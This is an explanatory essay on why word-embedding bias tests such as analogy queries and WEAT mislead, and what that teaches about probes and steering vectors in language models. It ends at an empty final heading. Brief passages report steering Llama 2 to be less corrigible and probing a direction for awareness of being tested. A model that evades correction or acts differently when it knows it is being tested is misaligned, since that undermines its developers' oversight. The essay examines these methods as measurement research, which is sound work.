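# What the failures of word-embedding bias tests teach about probes and steering vectors in language models

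## Word vectors, probes and the claims made from them

A word embedding is a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, that represents a word. A computer learns the numbers from the words that appear near it in a large body of text, so words that people use in similar ways get similar vectors. From 2016, researchers used embeddings to measure social bias, for example by checking whether the vector for "nurse" is closer to "she" than to "he". By 2021, other researchers had shown that the size, sign or even existence of many of these findings depended on choices in the measurement procedures, though some findings held up.

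Researchers now use much the same arithmetic on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They pick out a direction in the space of a model's internal numbers and give it a name such as "truth" or "awareness of being tested". They then measure those numbers along that direction, or shift them along it to change what the model writes. Embedding researchers also faced the question of whether the name fits the direction, and their mistakes are a good guide to those that language model researchers could make.

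### Embeddings, cosine similarity and projection

Real embeddings are long. The one that Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, mainly studied has 300 numbers for each of some 3 million words and phrases from Google News. Two numbers per word are enough to show the arithmetic:

she = (0.6, 0.8)  he = (−0.6, 0.8)  nurse = (0.28, 0.96)

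Each of these vectors has length 1. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For vectors of length 1, it is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. For nurse and she, it is 0.28 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.8 = 0.936. For nurse and he, it is 0.28 × (−0.6) + 0.96 × 0.8 = 0.6, so nurse is closer to she in this invented space.

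Subtracting he from she gives (1.2, 0), or (1, 0) after rescaling to length 1. This is a direction, and we project a word onto it by multiplying and adding as before. Nurse scores 0.28, a word at (−0.28, 0.96) scores −0.28, and a word at (0, 1) scores zero. Subtraction is attractive because it cancels whatever the two words share, which here is the second number. But every difference between them remains, and the arithmetic can't separate gender from the others.

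### Activations, probes and steering vectors

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It starts from a table of embeddings, one per token, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer and token position, it computes a vector called the activation. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, an activation has 3,072 numbers. The layers take context into account, so the activation at "bank" differs between a sentence about rivers and one about loans.

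A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property from the activations. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the name for probes of image-recognition networks. The paper likened probes to thermometers because a probe measures the network without changing it.

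The weights of a linear probe form a vector, so every linear probe gives a direction. Another method, which takes less computation, is to average the activations for examples that show the concept and subtract the average for examples that do not. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) compares the two methods, using 50 positive and 50 negative samples for each. The directions they give can differ. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes cases in which the two groups of activations overlap heavily along the line between their averages, although a trained linear classifier separates them fairly well.

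A steering vector is a direction that an experimenter adds to the activations while the model runs. The activation h becomes h + αv, where v is the vector and α sets the strength. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built steering vectors from multiple-choice questions. They ran each question through the model twice, once ending in the letter of the answer that shows a behaviour and once in the letter of the opposite answer. They took the difference between the activations at that letter, averaged it over all the questions, and added the result at every position after the user's prompt.

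One of the seven behaviours was corrigibility, roughly a willingness to let developers change the model. On 50 held-out questions, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57. Adding the vector raised this to 0.83, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.45.

### The recipe the two fields share

With the details stripped away, embedding tests and most probe and steering studies follow one procedure:

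1. Pick a contrast set, meaning paired words or prompts that differ in the concept: he and she, or an honest and a dishonest answer.
2. Average the vectors on each side and subtract one average from the other.
3. Project other vectors on the result and treat the projections as scores.
4. Give the direction the name of the concept.

Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten gendered word pairs, computed the difference within each pair instead of between averages, and kept the single line that accounts for most of the variation among the ten differences (the first principal component).

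Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, state that their method comes from word-embedding research. Using the embedding tables of language models, they built a direction for each of 28 scales, such as kind to cruel, from ten antonym pairs, and projected 301 words onto each direction. The projections correlated with people's ratings of the same words at between 0.3 and 0.7. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, applied the method to activations in the middle of the model and got correlations from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8. The method can therefore recover something people would recognise, but it returns a direction and a set of scores even when it has recovered nothing of the kind.

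Embeddings and activations differ in important ways. A word embedding has one vector for all the uses of a word, so the noun "man" shares its vector with the exclamation "oh man!" and the verb in "man the station", as Bolukbasi and colleagues point out. Activations separate such uses, but the experimenter also has to choose the prompts, the layer and the token position. The larger difference is that an experimenter can alter a language model's activations and watch its output change. A table of embeddings does nothing until someone builds another program on top of it, so embedding tests never had this kind of evidence.

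### From analogies to steering

*Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) made word-vector arithmetic famous. It showed that word pairs in the same relation differ by roughly the same vector, so that king − man + woman lands very close to queen. The same arithmetic can complete analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to ?", and the paper's best vectors answered almost 40% of 8,000 grammatical questions correctly, where guessing would get a small fraction of a percent. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to gender. It also projected occupations onto the line between he and she. Homemaker, nurse and receptionist fell nearest she, and maestro, skipper and protege nearest he. The positions correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each job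 was. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016; published in *Science* in 2017) introduced WEAT, the best-known association test, which scores how close two groups of target words lie to two groups of attribute words.

The critiques came between 2019 and 2021. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) proved that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, but still found, using a different measure, that a common embedding method amplifies the gender associations of stereotyped words. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) lists further problems. WEAT scores changed with word frequency and the choice of word lists, and they seemed not to predict bias in the tasks that used the embeddings. Meanwhile, attention was shifting to language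 models. Probing had grown steadily since 2016, and several groups published steering methods in 2023. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) searched Google Scholar for new papers that explicitly use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" and counted 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The phrase refers to the assumption behind the recipe, that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The assumption can be read strongly, as covering all the features a network uses, or weakly, as covering only some. The strong reading has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. The weak reading is hard to refute, because a defender can reply that any feature not represented as a direction was not one of the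 "some". Lee and colleagues conclude that there is no general answer to whether the hypothesis holds. It can be tested only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset.

A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the feature is defined. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues studied a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a disc was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player or the opponent reached 99% at one layer. The choice of dataset matters too. The GloVe word embeddings scored 75% on one set of analogy questions and under 30% on a larger one. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a concept, and a successful result cannot be assumed to hold for another model without a new test.

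### Null baselines, confounds, reliability and validity

A null baseline is the score a procedure gives when the thing it should detect is known to be absent. This score is often not what one would guess. Alain and Bengio trained probes on an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, whose weights were still random. The probes' error fell from 8% on the image to 2% inside the network. A researcher who saw only the 2% might have wrongly concluded that the network had learned about digits.

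A confound is another property that varies with the concept in the data and could produce the same score. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that the two prompts in a pair often differ in length, syntax or answer format as well as in the concept, so the direction may encode those differences.

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) uses a small example to show why accuracy cannot reveal the problem. For each restaurant review, T is 1 if the reviewer liked the service and 0 if not, and N is the same for the food. One score equals T, and another equals T + 0.5N. Under the mixed score, reviews that praise the service get 1 or 1.5 and the others get 0 or 0.5. Both scores therefore classify service perfectly, but the mixed score also changes with the reviewer's opinion of the food.

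The remaining two terms come from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. Van der Wal and colleagues recommend them for bias measures. Reliability is how far a score stays the same when arbitrary choices in the measurement change. One such choice is which token to read, since the idea of test awareness, for example, doesn't determine it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds a direction for awareness of being tested from 16 pairs of prompts and reads it at the last token of each new prompt. In five of the six models, the reading works best in the middle or later layers. In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, it is near chance everywhere except the first few layers, and the paper adds a reading averaged over all tokens for that model.

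Validity is the extent to which a score measures what it is supposed to measure. For example, shoe size can be measured very reliably, but it is a poor measure of intelligence.

### Four grades of claim

People who report on a direction may be claiming any of four things, and the wording often slides from one to another. Here is each of them for the test-awareness direction:

| Grade | What the claim comes to |
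| --- | --- |
| Readable | Scores along the direction separate test prompts from everyday prompts, including prompts that played no part in building it. |
| Specific | The scores follow whether the prompt is a test, and they stay put when only its length, format or subject changes. |
| Used | The model's answers depend on what its activations hold along this direction. |
| Trait | The model is aware that someone is testing it. |

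Accuracy on new examples is enough to show that a property is readable, provided it beats the null baseline. Showing that a measure is specific to the concept requires data in which the confound varies while the concept stays constant. Klein's mixed score would pass the first test perfectly but fail the second.

Lee and colleagues distinguish between whether a model forms a representation and whether it uses that representation to produce its output. A probe alone can show only the first. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes one test for use, which goes back to Elazar and colleagues. Researchers find the direction with a probe, remove it from the activations, and measure how much the model's performance changes. Steering also gives evidence of use, but it is weaker, because a model may respond to a large change along a direction that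 plays little part in its ordinary processing.

The grades are not strictly ordered, because a direction can affect the output without being specific. When Kozlowski and Boutyline steered a word along one scale, the model's ratings of that word also shifted on other scales, in proportion to the cosine similarity between the directions. In their illustration, steering "piano" towards "beautiful" also makes the model more likely to call a piano soft.

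A claim that a model has a trait, such as awareness, goes beyond all of this. A model could have a specific direction for text that looks like an exam question, and use it, without having anything that should be called awareness. Whether it is aware depends on how it behaves in situations unlike the 16 pairs, and partly on how one defines awareness.

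## Checking which answers an analogy query can return

An analogy query always returns some word, so it helps to check which words it could return before interpreting the result. The best-known evidence of gender bias in embeddings is "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse", but the standard software for such queries cannot return "doctor" as the answer.

### Three formulas

Take the query "a is to b as c is to ?". In "man is to doctor as woman is to ?", a is man, b is doctor and c is woman. The original method computes b − a + c and picks the word d whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, named this method 3CosAdd, because for vectors of length 1 it amounts to adding and subtracting three cosines:

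3CosAdd: the d with the largest cos(d, b) − cos(d, a) + cos(d, c)

The winner is a word that is similar to doctor and to woman without being too similar to man. One large term can decide the sum, though. When Levy and Goldberg tried "London is to England as Baghdad is to ?", they got Mosul, an Iraqi city, instead of Iraq. Mosul is closer to Baghdad (0.755 against 0.631), and this outweighed Iraq's slightly greater similarity to England (0.153 against 0.130). They proposed multiplying instead of adding, which gives small differences more influence, and Iraq then won:

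3CosMul: the d with the largest cos(d, b) × cos(d, c) / (cos(d, a) + 0.001)

The 0.001 prevents division by zero, and for embeddings they first rescale the cosines to lie between 0 and 1.

Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted a method that did not require anyone to think of "doctor" in the first place. They supplied only the words she and he, and scored every pair of words x and y in the vocabulary:

Pair score: cos(she − he, x − y) if x and y are no further apart than δ, and otherwise 0

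A high score means that x differs from y in nearly the same direction as "she" differs from "he". Bolukbasi and colleagues limited the distance between x and y to a threshold δ of 1, which for vectors of length 1 means a cosine of at least 0.5. They found that without this limit, the best partner for the vast majority of words is "her", because "her" is so much more feminine than most words. Levy and Goldberg also tried matching on direction alone, and it correctly answered 9% and 15% of the questions in two standard sets, compared with 54% and 63% for 3CosAdd.

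### The answer that the code rules out

Most implementations of 3CosAdd and 3CosMul exclude the input words when they search for d. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) mention this rule in a parenthesis in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, which introduced what became the standard set of 19,544 analogy questions. The rule does no harm on those questions, because the right answer is always a fourth word. But in "man is to doctor as woman is to ?", it excludes "doctor", the answer one would hope to get from an unbiased embedding. The pair score can't match "doctor" with itself either, because a word minus itself is zero, which has no direction.

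An invented space with three numbers per word shows what follows. The third number carries gender:

man = (1, 0, 0.1)  woman = (1, 0, −0.1)

doctor = (0.2, 0.98, 0)  nurse = (0.3, 0.95, 0)

Doctor − man + woman equals (0.2, 0.98, −0.2). Its cosine similarity is 0.981 with doctor, 0.975 with nurse, 0.215 with woman and 0.176 with man. Doctor is the closest word, but if the code excludes the three input words, the query returns nurse, even though nurse and doctor both have a zero in the gender coordinate. Swapping man and woman changes the query to (0.2, 0.98, 0.2) but leaves its cosines with doctor and nurse the same, so it returns nurse again. One could therefore also use this space to claim that woman is to doctor as man is to nurse.

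Bolukbasi and colleagues note in an appendix that the word closest to the query is often the input word, and that excluding it usually leads to two opposing analogies of this kind. Their remedy was the pair score, which works in the invented space. Nurse − doctor is (0.1, −0.03, 0), at right angles to woman − man, so the pair scores zero.

### Letting the input words back in

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, changed the code so that it could return the input words. On the standard question set, using the Google News embedding, the accuracy of 3CosAdd fell from 0.74 to 0.21 and that of 3CosMul from 0.75 to 0.47. Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, had already seen much the same with GloVe embeddings, where accuracy fell from 72% to 19%. The famous bias examples changed as well. 3CosAdd and 3CosMul gave the same answers:

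| Query | Input words barred | Input words allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| man is to doctor as woman is to ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to ? | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

Even when the doctor analogy is barred from returning its own input words, the answer depends on the choice of gender words. It is nurse only if the query uses he and she. With man and woman it is gynecologist, which is hard to call a stereotype because a gynecologist is a doctor whose patients are women. The top ten answers also include obstetrician and midwife, and Nissim and colleagues point out that the query leaves open whether the woman is supposed to be the professional or the patient.

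The pair score has settings of its own. One is the threshold, and another is the size of the vocabulary, since researchers often keep only the most frequent words. Nissim and colleagues fixed x as doctor, used man and woman as the gender pair, and varied both settings:

| Vocabulary | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 1.0 | Threshold 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 words | doctors | nurse | woman |
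| 50,000 words | doctors | midwife | woman |
| 100,000 words | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| All words | gynecologist | gynecologist | nurse midwife |

Bolukbasi and colleagues used the 50,000 most frequent words and a threshold of 1.0, which gives "midwife" for the doctor query. "Gynecologist" ranks 51,839th, so their cutoff only just excluded it. "Computer programmer" ranks 57,255th, so the pair score could not have produced the analogy in their title with that vocabulary. Nissim and colleagues trace that analogy to 3CosAdd. The doctor query has no known correct answer to tune these settings against, so a researcher could easily settle on the values that give the most striking result without meaning to mislead anyone.

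### Choosing the query and the word to print

Researchers also choose which queries to run and which of the returned words to print. *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (Manzini, Lim and colleagues, 2019) extended the work on gender to race and religion, using embeddings trained on Reddit posts from the United States. Nissim and colleagues traced the analogies across three versions of the paper.

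For the first version of their paper, Manzini and colleagues meant to ask "black is to criminal as caucasian is to ?". They accidentally ran "caucasian is to criminal as black is to ?" and picked "police" from the top answers. Their result was therefore the reverse of the claim in their title. The mistake is unusually informative because it was an unplanned test of the whole procedure, including the step where a person scans a list for a telling answer, and the procedure still produced a publishable bias from the wrong question.

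They corrected the direction in the second version. According to Nissim and colleagues, the input word would have ranked above the printed answer in five of the six new examples, and the printed answers had average ranks between 1.6 and 9.2. The president of the Association for Computational Linguistics showed analogies from this version in a speech opening the field's 2019 conference.

The final version keeps the old title but has another new set of analogies. Manzini and colleagues report that they trained five embeddings on the same data and kept only the analogies that all five produced. This guards against accidents of training but still allows picking from a long list. Nissim and colleagues looked up the printed words in those five embeddings, using 3CosAdd with the input words allowed as answers. On average, "landowner" ranked 3rd, "powerless" about 9th, "intellectually" 17th, "suburban"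 61st, "servicemen" 212th and "warzone" 7,172nd. "Warzone" was the printed answer to "christian is to familial as muslim is to ?", for which the top answers were familial, domestic and marital.

It is not clear which formula Manzini and colleagues used, and the ranks depend on the formula, so Nissim and colleagues tried all three. With each one, they failed to reproduce four of the six analogies even within the top ten answers. They also question the queries themselves, one of which starts from "jew is to greedy", already a stereotype, and asks for the Muslim counterpart. It is hard to say what an unbiased answer would be, so no answer could have counted against the hypothesis.

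The printed analogies add very little evidence that the Reddit embeddings had racial or religious bias, though they may still have been biased. Nissim and colleagues themselves hold that embeddings contain human biases, and Manzini and colleagues had a separate measure of bias based on average cosines.

### Similarity as a rival explanation

In the invented space, the query returned nurse because it was close to doctor. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, argue that the same thing happens in real embeddings. If a and c are very similar, subtracting a and adding c almost cancel out, so b − a + c lands near b. When b is excluded as an answer, the query returns a neighbour of b.

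Man and woman are very similar in the Google News embedding, with a cosine of 0.77, and each is the other's nearest word. Computer programmer and homemaker have a cosine of 0.50, compared with an average of 0.13 and a standard deviation of 0.11 for 100,000 random pairs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the query returns homemaker because it is close to computer programmer. They suspect this closeness is noise, since the words have no obvious linguistic relationship and neither is common.

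They then tested the idea on the 550 pairs in the standard question set that have nothing to do with gender, such as apple and apples, or a country and its capital. For each pair they asked "man is to x as woman is to ?", with one word of the pair as x. The answer was the other word for 22% of all the pairs and for 76% of the pairs made up of a singular and its plural, including "apples" for "apple".

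Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, had tested the same weakness by deleting parts of the question. For "banana is to bananas as dollar is to ?", one can ignore the first pair and return the word closest to "dollar". This method answered 70% of the plural questions correctly. Subtracting the difference between "bananas" and "banana" instead of adding it still answered 45% correctly.

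If the difference vectors determine the answers, reversing the questions should not change accuracy, because both directions use the same vectors. But accuracy fell by 0.11 on average. On questions that match US cities to their states, it fell from 0.69 to 0.17. Some of that drop is expected because many cities share one state, but that doesn't explain the drop from 0.90 to 0.53 on questions about countries and capitals.

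A single answer to an analogy query, including a gender analogy, is poor evidence of a relation, because similarity alone could have produced it. The relation may still contribute to the answer, though. In Linzen's main embedding, 3CosAdd beat the nearest-word shortcut in every category, with an average accuracy of 0.60 compared with about 0.24. Analogy queries also did not return 78% of Zhang and colleagues' unrelated pairs.

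Their account of homemaker is also incomplete. A cosine of 0.50 explains why homemaker was a candidate, but not why it ranked above the other words near computer programmer. The closeness also doesn't have to be noise, since both are occupations. Swapping man and woman would be a simple way to check whether the gender words affect the answer. The swap changes nothing in the invented space, because gender plays no part in the answer there. But Nissim and colleagues note that in real embeddings the swapped doctor query gives different results, so the gender words must have some effect.

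Zhang and colleagues' criticism is weaker when applied to the pair score, which requires x and y to be at most 1 apart and then ranks the pairs by direction. They describe the threshold as requiring a distance of exactly 1, and conclude that the method simply returns similar pairs. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the pair score with an older rule closely related to 3CosAdd, leaving out words that are gendered by definition. The older rule gave pairs such as east and west, eight and seven, and tripled and doubled. The pair score gave nurse and surgeon, feminine and manly, and volleyball and football, a list that a method responding only to similarity would not produce.

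### Why allowing the input words is not enough

If the unbarred query returns "doctor", that doesn't show that the embedding is unbiased. Nissim and colleagues found that "man is to king as woman is to ?" also returns "king", which is no evidence that the embedding fails to distinguish kings from queens by gender. Linzen found that other kinds of analogy also tend to return one of their own input words. With no words barred, questions like "debug is to debugging as scream is to ?" returned the third word, "scream", in 93% of cases and the second, "debugging", in another 5%.

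A little algebra explains why. For vectors of length 1, the query b − a + c is closer to some answer d than to the input word b only if

(c − a) · (d − b) > 1 − cos(b, d)

where the dot is the same multiplying and adding as in a projection. The left side is large when the two differences are long and point the same way. The right side is large when d is far from b. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, derived an equivalent condition and measured the two sides on 40 relations of 50 word pairs each. The left side was generally too small.

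In Zhang and colleagues' figures, man and woman have a cosine of 0.77, so the difference between their vectors has a length of 0.68. Computer programmer and homemaker have a cosine of 0.50, so their difference has a length of 1. For the query to return "homemaker" rather than "computer programmer", the cosine between these two differences would have to exceed 0.5 / 0.68, or about 0.74. Zhang and colleagues also found that the differences within ten standard gender pairs, such as she and he or daughter and son, had an average cosine of only 0.5 with one another. So even if the difference between homemaker and computer programmer matched the gender difference about as closely as these pairs match one another, a query allowed to return its input words would still return "computer programmer".

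The query therefore can't return the unremarkable answer when the input words are barred, and almost always returns it when they are allowed. Fournier and colleagues suggest dropping the query and measuring the differences between paired words directly, with shuffled pairs as a baseline. For countries and capitals, they would compute France − Paris, China − Beijing and so on, and measure how parallel these differences are. They would then repeat this with each country paired with the wrong capital. Their score is the chance that two differences from the true pairs are more parallel than two from the shuffled pairs. It is 0.5 if the correct pairing makes no difference and 1 if the differences from the true pairs are always more parallel.

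On the Google News embedding, inflections such as plurals scored 0.85. The unbarred query missed this regularity, returning the right answer to only 10% of those questions. Relations that depend on facts about the world, such as capitals, scored 0.56. Their difference vectors were fairly parallel (an average cosine of 0.20), but those from shuffled pairs were nearly as parallel (0.17). Countries sit in one region of the space and capitals in another, so the vector from any country to any capital points in roughly the same direction.

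The pattern also appears in the embedding tables of early language models. With BERT's table, the query answered 57% of the inflection questions correctly when the question's own words were excluded as answers, and 2% when they were allowed. The score against shuffled pairs was 0.82.

### The crowd workers' ratings

The best defence of the gender analogies is an experiment in the original 2016 paper. Bolukbasi and colleagues used the pair score to generate 150 pairs from "she" and "he", without picking any of the words by hand. They showed each pair to ten crowd workers in the United States and asked whether it made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype.

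At least half of the workers judged 72 of the pairs appropriate, such as queen and king or waitress and waiter. The paper counts 29 pairs, or 19%, as stereotypes. All ten workers called midwife and doctor a stereotype, and nine said the same of sewing and carpentry. Softball and baseball got eight votes, as did interior designer and architect. Many of the remaining pairs, such as pink and red, got few votes of either kind. The paper gives the cutoff for a stereotype as five votes, but its full list has 38 pairs with at least five votes and 29 with at least six, so the discrepancy does not inflate the reported figure.

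This design avoids most of the problems described so far. The pair score always returns 150 pairs, but the workers could have judged all of them appropriate or meaningless, so a result with no stereotypes was possible. The paper also reports every pair with its votes, including the pair "kinda" and "guy", which only one worker thought appropriate and none thought a stereotype.

As a rough comparison, Bolukbasi and colleagues ran the same procedure on a version of the embedding with the gender direction projected out, and the share of analogies that workers judged stereotypical fell from 19% to 6%. If the workers saw stereotypes in any two related words, the share should have stayed about the same.

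The experiment's instructions were flawed because they gave the workers "doctor : man :: nurse : woman" as an example of a stereotype. Three of the pairs with the most votes are midwife and doctor, registered nurse and physician, and nurse and surgeon, so the example may have increased their votes. It is less likely to have affected the votes for sewing and carpentry, or cosmetics and pharmaceuticals. A better comparison would have mixed in pairs of equally similar words that the pair score had ranked low, without telling the workers which were which.

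Even so, the ratings support the claim that, among pairs of closely related words that differ in roughly the way "she" differs from "he", a sizeable minority match stereotypes that Americans recognise. Gender stereotypes can therefore be read from the embedding, but this doesn't establish that gender alone explains the position of any particular pair, such as "computer programmer" and "homemaker".

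### A rule for any readout

Any method that turns vectors into words or labels, including those for language models, must be able to return the unremarkable answer, and the researcher must report the full ranking.

A probe that assigns each activation to one of six emotions will label even a tax form with an emotion unless "none" is an option. Adding that option is not enough, as the unbarred analogy query shows, because a probe that nearly always returns "none" is equally useless. The probe should therefore be tested both on cases where the right answer is known to be an emotion and on cases where it is known to be "none".

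Similarly, someone who names a direction "deception" after looking at the passages that score highest on it should publish the top passages in order, including the dull ones. Readers should be able to see where the passage that inspired the name ranked, even if it was 212th. They also need the scoring formula, any filters on what could appear, and the number of directions or queries the researcher tried.

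## Checking that an association test reads zero when there is no bias

An association test returns a number instead of a word, so it avoids the problem of barred answers. But the number means little unless an unbiased embedding would score about zero. Whether it would on WEAT, the best-known association test, depends on the word lists and on how common the words are.

### How WEAT works

Caliskan and colleagues built WEAT to test whether a program that learns from ordinary text picks up the associations that psychologists measure in people. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair concepts. People respond faster when the concepts seem to belong together, as flowers and pleasant things do. WEAT replaces reaction time with the cosine similarity between word vectors.

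The test needs two equally long lists of target words, such as flowers and insects, and two lists of attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. It has four steps:

1. **Association of one word.** Average the target word's cosines with the first attribute list, and subtract its average cosine with the second.
2. **Group difference.** Average these associations over each target list, and subtract the second average from the first.
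3. **Effect size.** Divide the group difference by the standard deviation of the associations of all the target words together.
4. **Permutation test.** Pool the target words, split them into two equal groups in every possible way, and recompute the group difference each time. The p-value is the share of splits that give a larger difference than the real one.

Suppose the associations with pleasantness are 0.10 for rose, 0.06 for tulip, −0.02 for ant and −0.06 for wasp. The flowers average 0.08 and the insects average −0.04, so the difference is 0.12. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the four numbers, 0.063, gives an effect size of 1.9. There are six ways to split the four words into a first and a second pair, and none gives a larger difference than the real one, so the p-value is 0.

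Caliskan and colleagues got an effect size of 1.50 with 25 flowers, 25 insects, and GloVe embeddings trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. European American first names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were (effect size 1.41), and male names were closer to career words and female names to family words (1.81). They found every human association they looked for. They warned that the effect sizes and p-values don't mean what they do in the psychological test, because the "subjects" in WEAT are words, not people.

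### What a large effect size means

Psychologists conventionally call an effect size of 0.8 large, which makes 1.50 look enormous. But WEAT divides by a standard deviation that already includes the difference between the groups. If D is the group difference and V is the average variance within the groups, the variance of all the target words together is D²/4 + V, so

effect size = D / √(D²/4 + V)

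If the words within each group all have the same association, V is zero and the effect size is 2, or −2 if D is negative. *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) proves that the effect size can't go beyond these limits.

The effect size therefore depends on how large D is compared with the spread within the groups. If every association in the flower example were a hundred times smaller, the effect size would still be 1.9. It also doesn't reliably show how cleanly the two groups separate. When Schröder and colleagues tested job titles on DistilBERT, a small language model, a shorter list separated the stereotypically male and female jobs better than a longer one but got a lower effect size. They recommend using WEAT to confirm that a bias exists but advise against using it to compare amounts of bias.

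### Door and curtain

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the extreme case, with a single word in each list. A one-word list has no variation, so V is zero and the effect size is always 2 or −2, unless the two words' associations are identical. With "masculine" and "feminine" as the attributes, the associations of "door" and "curtain" differ by 0.021. Each lies 0.0105 from their average, so the standard deviation is 0.0105 and the effect size is 0.021 / 0.0105 = 2.

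| Target words | Attribute words | Group difference | Effect size | Printed p-value | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| door, curtain | masculine, feminine | 0.021 | 2 | 0 | door is more male |
| door, curtain | woman, man | 0.071 | 2 | 0 | door is more female |
| door, curtain | girlish, boyish | −0.042 | −2 | 0.5 | inconclusive |
| dog, cat | womanly, manly | 0.001 | 2 | 0 | dog is more female |

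Swapping the attribute words reverses the test's result for "door", and a difference of a thousandth between "dog" and "cat" produces the largest possible effect size.

The p-values provide no evidence for the two opposite results on "door", which Ethayarajh and colleagues call highly statistically significant. Two target words can be split only two ways, and reversing the real split changes only the sign of the difference. The p-value is the share of splits whose difference exceeds the real one, so it is 0 when the real difference is positive and 0.5 when it is negative. Listing "boyish" before "girlish" would have changed the third row from inconclusive to significant. Permutation tests usually count the real split as one of those at least as large as itself, which would make the lowest possible p-value here 0.5.

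Caliskan and colleagues used longer lists, with at least six words in each target list. Sixteen words can be split into two lists of eight in 12,870 ways, enough for a small p-value to be meaningful. The example shows how the formula can fail and that "masculine" and "man" are not interchangeable, but it doesn't show that the published results are wrong.

### Neutral words and word frequency

Ethayarajh and colleagues' other result is harder to escape by using longer lists. A cosine is the sum of products of matching numbers (the dot product), divided by the lengths of the two vectors. GloVe and the training method behind the best-known word2vec embeddings fit the dot products to how often words occur near each other, after allowing for how common each word is. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore call a word w neutral between two attribute words x and y if w · x = w · y. Writing |x| for the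 length of x, the association of a neutral word is

cos(w, x) − cos(w, y) = (w · x / |w|) × (1/|x| − 1/|y|)

Unless w · x is zero, the score is zero only when x and y have the same length. Earlier work found that the squared length of a word's vector is linear in the logarithm of the word's frequency. So, in general, a neutral word scores zero only if the two attribute words are equally common.

For example, if both dot products are 3, w has length 3, and x and y have lengths 2 and 2.5, then the cosines are 0.5 and 0.4. The neutral word therefore gets an association of 0.1, almost five times the difference that made "door" masculine.

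Ethayarajh and colleagues thought this problem often goes unnoticed in gender tests because pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally frequent. But in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2022) found that "man" was almost twice as common as "woman" in the English Wikipedia. The gap was larger for the pronouns, with 11.8 million uses of "he" and 3.5 million of "she".

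The algebra doesn't establish how large the problem is. WEAT subtracts the scores of one group of target words from those of another, so an error that affects both groups equally cancels out. The proof also assumes that an embedding reproduces the word counts exactly, which real embeddings don't.

### Shuffling Wikipedia

Valentini and colleagues applied the first step of WEAT, with eight female and eight male attribute words from Caliskan and colleagues, to every word that occurs at least 100 times in Wikipedia, about 222,000 words. In both word2vec and GloVe embeddings, the most frequent words were on average more strongly associated with the male attribute words than with the female ones.

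This could have come from Wikipedia's text, since common words might really appear more often in male contexts. To find out, they put all the words of Wikipedia in random order and trained new embeddings on the result, repeating this five times and averaging the scores. Shuffling keeps the frequency of every word but destroys its context, so the shuffled text contains no information about which words appear in male or female contexts.

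The lean towards male remained, and it grew with frequency. For words with more than about 10,000 occurrences, the lean was large compared with the spread of scores among words of similar frequency. In GloVe, rare words leaned female. Valentini and colleagues suggest that embeddings store frequency as well as meaning, which puts frequent words near other frequent words, and the male attribute words are mostly more frequent than the female ones.

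They also tried a score that uses no vectors, the logarithm of how much more likely a word is to appear near the female words than near the male words. On shuffled text it leaned slightly male at all frequencies, with no clear trend. The score therefore isn't quite zero without bias, but a constant error is easy to subtract. However, it misses associations between words that appear in similar contexts but not together, and it is noisy for rare words.

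### Making "he" rarer

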